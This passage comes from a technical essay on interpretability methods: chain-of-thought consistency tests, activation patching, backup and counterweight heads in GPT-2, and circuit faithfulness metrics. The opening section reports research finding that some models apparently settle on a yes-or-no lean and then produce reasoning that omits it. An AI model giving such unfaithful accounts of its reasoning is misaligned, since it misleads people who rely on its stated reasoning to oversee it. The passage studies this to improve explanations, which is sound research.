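Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if it met three conditions: the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points across similar questions, and the correct answer to the less accurate question was the one the model leaned away from. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. When they drew more responses from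 the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

This test resembles realistic use more closely than the hint test, but the causal inference is weaker. Researchers infer the suspected cause, a bias towards yes or no, from a pattern of answers, whereas in the hint test they can insert and remove it themselves. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled the direction of causality. The order of the names might affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then determine its answer. In that case, the order would influence the reasoning, but the stated steps would still be real causes of the answer.

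They favour a different explanation, in which the lean comes first and the model then finds arguments to fit it. Two findings support this explanation. The models sometimes changed the facts they cited between the two questions, and probes could partly detect the lean in a model's activations before it began to reason. As with other probe results, detecting the lean doesn't show that the model used it.

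Arcuschin and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to a model's internal computation. It is clearly not sufficient, because a model that favours neither yes nor no can still omit other influences from its chain of thought. Whether it is necessary depends on how much a faithful chain of thought may leave out. If the wording of a question changes which facts a model recalls, two contradictory chains of thought could each correctly report the facts that led to the answer and omit only the effect of the wording.

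## Patching a component when others can take over

Deleting a chain of thought can't show whether the chain preempted a backup process, because the backup produces the answer once the chain is gone. The same problem arises when researchers remove part of a network, such as an attention head. But researchers who can access the network's activations can also stop a suspected backup from responding, and doing so often changes the results.

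### Noising and denoising

To *patch* a component, a researcher replaces its activation with the value it had in a run on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which a model should complete with "Rome" and "Paris". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved value. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, the component carries information about the landmark. Patching a component that does the same job on both prompts, such as recognising that the text is English, doesn't change the output.

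The prompt whose answer the researcher wants to explain is the *clean* prompt, and the other is the *corrupted* prompt. *Noising* copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the answer changes. *Denoising* copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the answer returns. Noising is a but-for test, while denoising is a weak kind of sufficiency test, because everything the two prompts share can still help produce the answer. The activation of a component late in the network also carries the results of all the earlier components that fed into it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two procedures are not symmetric and can pick out different components.

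Both differ from plain *ablation*, which sets an activation to zero or to an average. The activation may never be zero on real text, so setting it to zero can make the rest of the network behave oddly.

### The indirect object circuit

Much of the research on backup components uses an example from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences that contain two names. In one sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measured performance by the *logit difference*, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it converts scores into probabilities. This difference averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.

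A circuit of 26 heads carries out most of the task. Some heads detect that one name appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three *name mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the score of the right name. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head.

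Wang and colleagues found the name movers by *path patching*. They measured each head's direct influence on the output by noising that head and freezing all the others at their clean-run values, so that only the feed-forward blocks could respond. They then removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had made up for the loss. They labelled eight of these *backup name mover heads*, a number they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behaved much like name movers, and one attended mainly to the wrong name and copied it.

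This looks like the rock example, with the name movers in Suzy's role and the backup heads in Billy's. If so, an explanation of the answer "Mary" should mention the name movers, even though the model would have given the same answer without them.

### Self-repair in other models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar *self-repair* in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one layer at a time. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during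 training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2 learned to compensate because of dropout.

That study compares two measures. The *total effect* of removing a component lets everything after it respond. The *direct effect* holds all other components at the values they had in the original run. A toy model shows how far apart the two can be:

*y* = *x* + *f*, where *f* = 0 if *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise

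Here *u* is the input, and *x* normally equals *u*, so *f* is 0 and the output *y* is *u*. If a researcher sets *x* to 0, *f* becomes *u* and the output stays the same, so the total effect is zero. If the researcher also holds *f* at its actual value of 0, the output changes from *u* to 0.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates, and suggest that Halpern's theory might help answer this. It does in the toy model, because his 2015 definition allows *f* to be held at its actual value, which makes *x* a cause of the output even though *x* has no total effect.

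In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to individual heads in several model families, using ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the output. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head.

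Some of this repair came from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the output. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. By a rough estimate, this made up for 30% of a head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda think that repair is less of a danger to circuit research when it is incomplete, because that research only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly point out that if a backup restores 70% of a head's effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. This is reasonable for averages over many prompts, but less reassuring for someone who wants to explain one answer, because the repair may have been complete on that prompt.

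### What single ablations miss

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that counterfactual methods systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a third that predicts country names. On a narrow set of prompts, either of the first two may be enough to push the third close to its maximum. Removing just one changes little, so a researcher who tests neurons one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Mueller expects such redundancy to be common, because researchers can prune networks heavily with little loss of performance. The omissions could also be biased, since networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

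Mueller calls backup heads a case of preemption and says that simple ablations would find the preempting component but miss the backup until someone removed the preempting component. This is right about the backup if it is inactive in the normal run, and right about the preempting component if the backup compensates only partly or the researcher holds later components fixed. If the backup compensates fully, as in the toy model, removing the preempting component does not change the output, so the test misses both.

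This can happen in a real network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, noised each of GPT-2 small's heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Noising head 9.6, a name mover, *raised* the average logit difference by 0.473. Ranking the heads by how much noising each one lowered the logit difference would have put head 9.6 in 142nd place out of 144. Wang and colleagues were able to identify it as a name mover because path patching stopped the other heads from responding.

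### Why noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive exactly how the two procedures differ. Let *a* be the clean prompt and *a*′ the corrupted one, and let *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) be the output on the clean prompt when component *M* has its value from the corrupted run. Denoising measures the *pure indirect effect* (PIE), and noising measures what they call the *natural indirect effect* (NIE):

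PIE = *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*′)

NIE = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′))

The difference between them is an *interaction* (INT):

INT = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) + *Y*(*a*′)

So NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction term, INT, measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the network is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. Researchers who noise a component and report the result as its own contribution are counting the interaction as part of that contribution.

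The corrupted prompts in these experiments replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so no name appeared twice. Some of the results, in units of logit difference, were:

| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
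| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 5.5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest effect of all 144 heads by denoising but only the 12th largest by noising, because the interaction cancels nearly 90% of the denoising effect. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a similar result from a different kind of ablation, in which heads 9.9 and 10.0 showed almost no effect one at a time, although they contributed in pairs.

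Denoising has the opposite weakness. Head 5.5 helps detect the repeated name, but its information is of little use in a corrupted run where the rest of the network is processing three different names. Denoising therefore gives it almost no credit, while noising ranks it second, and neither ranking is just the correct one with some error added.

How much the two rankings disagree depends on the task and the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated rank correlations across all heads, where 1 means that the rankings are identical. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the indirect object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. The correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium for the indirect object task with unrelated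 names, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for completing a date range with a later year.

The reason is mathematical. For smooth networks, they prove that

INT = *δ_M*ᵀ *H̄* *δ_B*

where *δ_M* is the change in the component's activation between the two prompts, *δ_B* is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and *H̄* is the average curvature of the function that the later layers compute. Similar prompts make the first two small. If the later layers simply add up their inputs, the curvature is zero and so is the interaction.

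Choosing very similar prompts therefore makes noising and denoising agree, but it can hide part of the circuit. When the names are swapped, one name still appears twice in the corrupted prompt, and noising no longer ranks head 5.5 among the top 26. Interactions were also practically zero in 99 of 129 artificial networks that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods, so success on these networks may be weak evidence of how well a method handles backups.

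Groups of heads also interact. Noising the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The contribution of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is working. They add 1.44 to the logit difference when it is, but once the circuit has lost its information, they push the model towards the wrong name, so noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

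### Two components

A two-component example shows which causal structures these measures can distinguish. Let *X* = 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one, and let *M1* = *X* in every case. The output *Y* is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The last column shows how much *Y* falls when a researcher noises *M1* in the clean run while holding *M2* at its actual value.

| Case | Equations | Noising *M1* (NIE) | Denoising *M1* (PIE) | INT | Noising *M1* with *M2* held |
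|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | *M2* = *X*; *Y* = *M1* or *M2* | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both needed | *M2* = *X*; *Y* = *M1* and *M2* | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Full preemption | *M2* = *X* and not *M1*; *Y* = *M1* or *M2* | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the first case, noising *M1* has no effect because *M2* is still 1. Denoising *M1* restores the output because one component is enough. In the second case, noising *M1* changes the output, and denoising it does not restore the output. Heimersheim and Nanda had already described these two patterns, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat them as special cases of interaction.

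Full preemption gives the same three values as overdetermination. In the clean run, *M1* is 1 and keeps *M2* at 0. Noising *M1* lets *M2* become 1, which preserves the output, so NIE is 0. In the corrupted run everything is 0, and setting *M1* to 1 restores the output, so PIE is 1 and INT is again −1. A negative interaction for *M1* can therefore mean that another component was contributing at the same time, or that another component was inactive but would have taken over without *M1*. Noising both components doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it removes the output in both.

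Holding *M2* at its actual value does distinguish preemption from overdetermination, just as holding the direct route fixed distinguished preempting from redundant text. Noising *M1* then removes the output under preemption, because *M2* stays at 0, but not under overdetermination, because *M2* stays at 1.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran an experiment of this kind on the indirect object circuit. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. When they also froze the likely backup heads at their outputs from the intact run, the logit difference fell sharply. This is good evidence that the name movers, as a group, contributed to the logit difference in a way that removing them alone had hidden.

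### Finding the backup

A researcher has to identify a backup before holding it fixed. In the preemption case, noising or denoising *M2* has no effect because its value is 0 on both prompts, so by those tests it looks irrelevant to the task. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so no score based on these facts about the intact network can distinguish them.

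One method measures how much the effect of ablating a component grows after the main components are removed. In a test that removed the name mover heads, it scored 0.941 at ranking the eight documented backup heads above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665. Removing other groups of three heads instead did similar damage, but the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on removing the name movers in particular.

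Vaidyanathan and colleagues found much less evidence of backup behaviour in some of the same heads. If the name movers were suppressing the four backup heads that resemble them, noising those heads should do more damage once the name movers are gone. The effect of noising changed by no more than 0.02 for three of the heads and by 0.10 for the fourth. The first three all had negative interactions with the network as a whole, which might have suggested they were backups for the name movers.

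These findings don't directly contradict each other. Gong and colleagues set activations to zero and measured changes across all possible next tokens, whereas the other experiments used activations from corrupted prompts and measured only the two names. A ranking can also be good even if some backups change little. But the label "backup head" evidently covers several kinds of behaviour, so an explanation that names a head as a backup needs to specify what that head backs up.

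Finding the right witness by brute force is also hard. For any one head in GPT-2 small, a researcher could hold fixed any of 2¹⁴³ (about 10⁴³) sets of other heads. Holding all the other heads fixed avoids the search, but it reveals only the head's direct influence on the output. Head 5.5 affects the output through other heads, so holding those heads fixed would block its effect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) narrows the search by specifying in advance which variables can be causes and which can be witnesses. That makes the definition usable, but the verdict then depends on a good choice of witnesses.

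### Backups and counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most apparent self-repair comes from *counterweights*, components that oppose the main ones all the time, rather than from components that take over. Removing a main component also removes the opposition to it, so the output falls less than expected. Rushing and Nanda had already found neurons of this kind.

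To test the idea, they had four models judge statements as true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect. Instead of just removing the signal in these neurons, they varied its strength, *λ*, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement). The contribution of a later component *r* roughly followed a straight line:

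*E_r*(*λ*) = own*_r* + *γ_r* *λ*

A counterweight has a negative slope *γ_r*. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. This proportion isn't representative, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components associated with words for truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

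A network can contain a backup even if its output changes in a straight line as a head is weakened. Suppose the head's contribution to the output, *H*, is normally 3. In one network, a counterweight contributes −(2/3)*H* and the remaining components contribute 2. In another, a backup contributes 2 − (2/3)*H* and the remaining components contribute nothing. In both networks, the output falls linearly from 3 to 2 as *H* is reduced to 0. If a researcher removes the head and freezes the second component at its actual value, both outputs fall to 0. The networks differ only when the researcher removes the second component from the intact network, which raises the output to 5 if that component was a counterweight and leaves it at 3 if it was a backup.

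A faithful explanation should distinguish backups from counterweights. If there is a backup, the head supplied all 3 units, and simple removal understates its contribution. If there is a counterweight, the head supplied 3 units but also caused the counterweight to subtract 2, so its net contribution was 1. Simple removal measures this correctly, while freezing overstates it. If the counterweight cancelled the head completely, freezing would make the head look like a cause of an output it never changed. Witnesses produce a similar false positive for switches.

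The evidence from the indirect object circuit favours a mixture. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that negative name mover 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact network but raises it by 0.27 after the name movers are removed. That change of about 1.5 is larger than the combined change of about 1.1 across all eight backup heads. More than half of the 1.1 comes from head 11.2, which also goes from hindering the right answer to helping it. These changes aren't strictly additive, but they suggest that much of the repair comes from heads that stop opposing the right answer. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 also start to support that answer, so they do more than a counterweight that merely stops acting.

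### Are the effects just additive?

One might object that the theory of actual causation deals with events that either happen or don't, while networks are continuous. If each component adds a little to the output, removing any one of them makes a measurable difference, and few causes are truly redundant. Mueller concedes much of this, noting that effects in networks are usually additive and that, as of 2024, no one had shown that large language models contain simultaneous causes that are each fully sufficient.

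The interaction results make the objection testable, because purely additive effects would give an interaction of zero. The effects in the indirect object circuit are clearly not additive. Full redundancy still seems rare, but partial redundancy is easy to find. On the date-range task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating one of GPT-2 small's feed-forward blocks lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops.

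Mueller also points out that researchers who measure continuous effects usually then keep only the components above some threshold, which brings back the all-or-nothing problem. The model's answer also involves a threshold, because the model outputs one token rather than a set of scores. Suppose three heads each add 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and everything else contributes −3. The total is 3, so the model outputs "Mary". Removing any one head lowers the total to 1, and the model still outputs "Mary". The heads' effects on the logit difference are additive, but no single head passes the but-for test for the answer. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, any two of the heads are jointly a cause, so each head is part of a cause.

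Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in both directions to catch components that one direction misses, as does Mueller. But if the outcome is the model's answer, patching in both directions can still miss all three heads. Suppose the heads contribute nothing on the corrupted prompt, so the total there is −3. Denoising one head raises it to −1, and the model still outputs "John". Noising and denoising then both give 0, as they would for a head that had nothing to do with the task. Measuring the logit difference, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise, reveals all three heads. But it explains why the score was 3, and a user who asks why the model output "Mary" is asking about the token.

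## Scoring a circuit by what it can do alone

Patching changes one or a few components while the rest of the network runs normally. To evaluate a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit instead and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They call the result the circuit's faithfulness, but a circuit can get a perfect score even if it is not a correct account of what led the model to its output.

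### Faithfulness, completeness and sparsity

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness score as

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference. *N* is the full network, *C* is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit scores 1 if its *m* matches the full network's and 0 if it matches the fully ablated network's. Many circuits are sets of *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output to another. For these, researchers replace only the signals on the edges outside the circuit.

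The full network always scores 1, so researchers also look for *sparsity*, meaning that the circuit contains few of the network's edges. A third standard is *completeness*, meaning that the circuit includes everything that affects the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers first tested this by knocking out the same parts of the circuit and of the full model and comparing the results. Many now remove the circuit from the network and check that performance collapses.

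The faithfulness score is a sufficiency test, so it resembles the NESS test, which looks for sets of actual facts that guarantee the outcome. But a NESS set has to guarantee the outcome whatever values the other variables take, while a circuit only has to work with the ablation values the researcher chose. NESS also requires a cause to be a necessary part of its set. Sparsity encourages this by favouring circuits without unnecessary components, but doesn't ensure it. Most importantly, a NESS set contains only values that variables actually had, whereas a circuit's components recompute their activations during the test, and these may differ from the activations in the original run.

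### A circuit made only of a backup

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Let *M1* be a component that produces the output and *M2* a backup that *M1* keeps inactive. *B* = 1 means that the prompt gives the backup what it needs:

*M2* = *B* and not *M1*; *Y* = *M1* or *M2*

In the actual run *M1* = 1 and *B* = 1, so *M2* = 0 and *Y* = 1. On the corrupted prompt all four variables are 0, and ablating a component sets it to 0.

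| Circuit | Output with only this circuit kept | Faithfulness score | Output with this circuit removed | Role in the actual run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M1* | 1 | 1 | 1 | produced the output |
| *M2* | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| *M1* and *M2* | 1 | 1 | 0 | *M1* produced the output |

The circuit that contains only the backup, *M2*, gets a perfect score because ablating *M1* turns *M2* on. It is also as sparse as the circuit with only *M1*. Completeness doesn't distinguish the two circuits either, since the output stays the same when either component is removed. Only the circuit with both components passes all the tests, and it includes *M2*, which did nothing in the original run.

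A researcher can distinguish the two by freezing the kept component at its value from the original run. *M2* then stays at 0 when *M1* is ablated, so the score of *M2* falls from 1 to 0, while the score of *M1* stays at 1. But freezing a whole circuit at once would make the test too easy to pass, because the last component before the output would then be sufficient by itself, whatever produced its activation. The researcher has to check the circuit link by link, as the NESS test does with its chains.

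GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit is a similar case. The published circuit of 26 heads recovered 87% of the logit difference. Removing only the three name movers from the full model leaves about 95% of it, so the other 141 heads, though not a sparse circuit, would score higher than the published one despite lacking the heads that mainly output the name.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller example, a chain of three edges in GPT-2 that prefers the right name in 86.7% of sentences when every other edge carries zero. The chain runs from the input through the first feed-forward block to head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which *lower* the right name's score in the intact network. The likely explanation is that the chain supplies the text the head copies but not the signals that direct its attention.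 The head would then attend equally to every word and lower the score of each name it reads. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "John" would be lowered more and "Mary" would score higher. If this is right, the circuit succeeds because its main component behaves differently in isolation.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this kind of change *context distortion*. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and looked for cases where the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the model's answer less often on new prompts. This happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits found by four discovery methods, depending on the method. It also happened among circuits they made by randomly swapping components in and out of known ones. For these circuits, on a task about completing date ranges, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when they replaced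 the missing signals with zeros instead of values from other prompts. They then selected 100 persistent cases and restored some of the intact model's signals, which reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of them.

This is good evidence that altering the rest of the network affects a circuit's score. But Geng and colleagues also replaced the rest of the network when they measured which circuit was better, so a circuit made only of a backup would pass their test too.

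Compact backups may be uncommon. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for them in four models. The researchers removed the circuit for a task and ran the same discovery method on what remained, and the new circuits had faithfulness close to zero. They note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more edges.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Redundancy also causes problems when all the components are active. Chen, Yang and colleagues analyse circuits as combinations of three types of *gate*, which describe how a component *B* responds to components *A1* and *A2*. In an AND gate, *B* is active only if both *A1* and *A2* are. In an OR gate, one is enough. In an ADDER gate, their contributions add, so *B* = *A1* + *A2*.

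A very small transformer can implement all three. Suppose two attention heads each output 1, and *x* is the sum of the outputs that remain after any ablation. With ReLU(*z*) equal to *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, the gates are:

- **AND:** ReLU(*x* − 1), which is 1 only if both heads are active.
- **OR:** 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which is 1 if at least one head is active.
- **ADDER:** ReLU(*x*), which falls whenever either head is removed.

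As in the earlier two-component example, noising finds every edge of an AND gate but can miss those of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Both find ADDER edges.

The search method also affects which edges noising finds in an OR gate. ACDC, a widely used method, tests edges in turn and permanently removes those that seem unimportant. If the gate has two edges, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, because the gate now depends on it. EAP, a faster method, uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect with all the others in place, so it misses both.

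The paper combines the gates in a toy circuit:

*B1* = *A1* and *A2*; *B2* = *A3* or *A4*; *C* = *B1* + *B2*

These components have six edges between them. The smallest circuit with perfect faithfulness has five, because it can drop the edge from either *A3* or *A4*. The smallest with perfect completeness also has five, but it drops the edge from *A1* or *A2*, since removing one edge is enough to turn off an AND gate. In general, the smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge for each OR gate.

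Searching for the smallest faithful circuit therefore leaves out causes. If *A3* and *A4* were both active, each was at least part of a cause of the output, like the two fires, but the smallest circuit with a perfect faithfulness score omits one of them.

### Combining noising and denoising

To recover whole gates, Chen, Yang and colleagues run both procedures and compare the resulting circuits. They classify edges found only by noising as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges. The two circuits need to be about the same size, or the method will misclassify some ADDER edges.

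They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including indirect object identification, and with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, which indicates that the combined circuits were more complete. They also varied less between random seeds. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, as the theory predicts, because missing OR branches don't affect the faithfulness score.

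The researchers also checked the classification by removing one or two edges that fed the same component. Removing a second edge did little further damage at AND gates but a lot at ADDER gates. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is weak confirmation because the method partly uses that lack of effect to classify edges as OR. In the indirect object task, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions, which fits the idea that OR gates connect interchangeable parts.

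The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER gates depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds of edge, EAP found far fewer OR edges, and a method that learns which edges to keep found mostly ADDER edges. These proportions therefore don't measure how much redundancy GPT-2 contains. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output under every method.

Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that any circuit can be broken down into these three gates, but none of them includes a "not", which the backup example needs. Even so, their method would do better on that example than the faithfulness score does. Noising only the edge from *M1* to *Y* removes the output, because *M2* still receives the signal that *M1* is active and so stays at 0. Denoising that edge restores the output. The method would therefore keep *M1*, the actual cause, and label its edge an ADDER edge, but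 it would leave out *M2*, so the resulting circuit would not show that a backup existed.

### Different circuits with equal scores

If a network has ten OR gates with two edges each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small circuits with perfect faithfulness. Neither faithfulness nor size can determine which of them to report.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the circuits that could do a network's task alone, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and found 85 different circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly alone. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted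 circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't make the explanation unique. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers.

Results from GPT-2 are similar to those from these toy networks. Chen, Jin and colleagues obtained two indirect object circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, by penalising overlap with a circuit they had already found. Each chose the right name every time when run alone, but they shared only 96 edges. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a circuit for the same task that scored 0.89 on a patching test and 1.00 on an ablation test. This circuit shared no heads with the published one, and 12 of its 15 components were feed-forward blocks.

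Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are not backups, because they are all active when the model runs normally. Their main test can't establish this, since it sets everything outside a circuit to zero, which could itself activate a backup. Their removal results also don't fit two circuits that work independently, like the two fires. Removing the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the larger one's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Perhaps the larger circuit depends on the 96 shared edges, or perhaps it works only when the rest of the network is set to zero.

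Circuits that look different may also describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the text, varying only how common the words were. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one group of words also worked with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that discovery methods sample from a set of interchangeable circuits.

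They also found that a common shortcut can hide these differences. Some researchers keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, not just the edges the search selected. Doing so raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so part of a high score may come from connections outside the reported circuit.

### The choice of ablation

Even a single circuit's score depends on how it is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders rescored the published indirect object circuit with different methods. The original 87% came from replacing heads with their average activations at particular word positions. Other reasonable choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score, while ablating at every position lowered it. Scores also varied widely between prompts. A few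 reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer built to compute the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries position information that is the same on every prompt. Replacing that signal with its value from another prompt changes nothing, so by that test the edge isn't part of the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the information, so the edge has to be included. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation.

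The choice still isn't arbitrary, because the replacement value corresponds to *x*′, the alternative with which definitions of actual causation compare the actual value. With average activations from sentences with other names, the score measures how well the circuit explains why the model output "Mary" rather than another name. With zeros, the score also covers why the model output a name at all. A faithfulness score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the ablation method.

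Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, extended this work from scores to the circuits themselves. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. When they resampled the prompts and repeated the search, the average overlap was 0.561. In one test on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, they changed how the search averaged effects and which replacement values it used. The new circuit had an overlap of 0.086 with the most typical one, yet the two disagreed with the full model almost equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts.

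Some of this variation is noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out that unstable results are consistent with there being no unique circuit but don't prove it, because better estimates or more data might reduce the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method that finds more stable circuits than a standard method at comparable faithfulness, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between random seeds for image classifiers. Stability is useful, but a perfectly stable method can still return the wrong circuit, as it would in the backup example if it always returned *M2*.

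### What benchmarks reward

MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of a network's edges to all of them. It summarises the results in two scores, where *k* is the share of edges in the circuit *Cₖ*:

CPR = ∫ *f*(*Cₖ*) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*Cₖ*)| d*k*

The better a circuit performs the task, the higher its CPR, even if it outperforms the full model. Leaving out components that oppose the right answer can therefore raise a circuit's CPR. CMD measures how far the circuit's performance is from the model's in either direction, so lower is better, and leaving out those components can make the score worse.

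Methods score well on both metrics by reproducing the behaviour with few edges, and neither metric measures what happens when the circuit is removed. Methods therefore score better if they keep one branch of an OR gate and leave out the rest. The metrics also can't distinguish *M1* from *M2* in the backup example, because *f* is the same for both.

MIB includes one model trained to implement a known circuit for the indirect object task, and it scores methods on how well they rank that circuit's edges above the others. Because the circuit is known, MIB can penalise a method for reporting the wrong components, even if those components would be sufficient for the task. But Chen, Jin and colleagues object that benchmarks of this kind assume a single correct circuit, which ordinary models may not have.

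No current benchmark appears to include deliberately planted redundancy. The artificial networks in which Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interactions rarely pose the problem of redundancy. A better test would contain a component known to produce the output and a backup known to be inactive, and would score methods higher for telling them apart.

### When a sufficient circuit is enough

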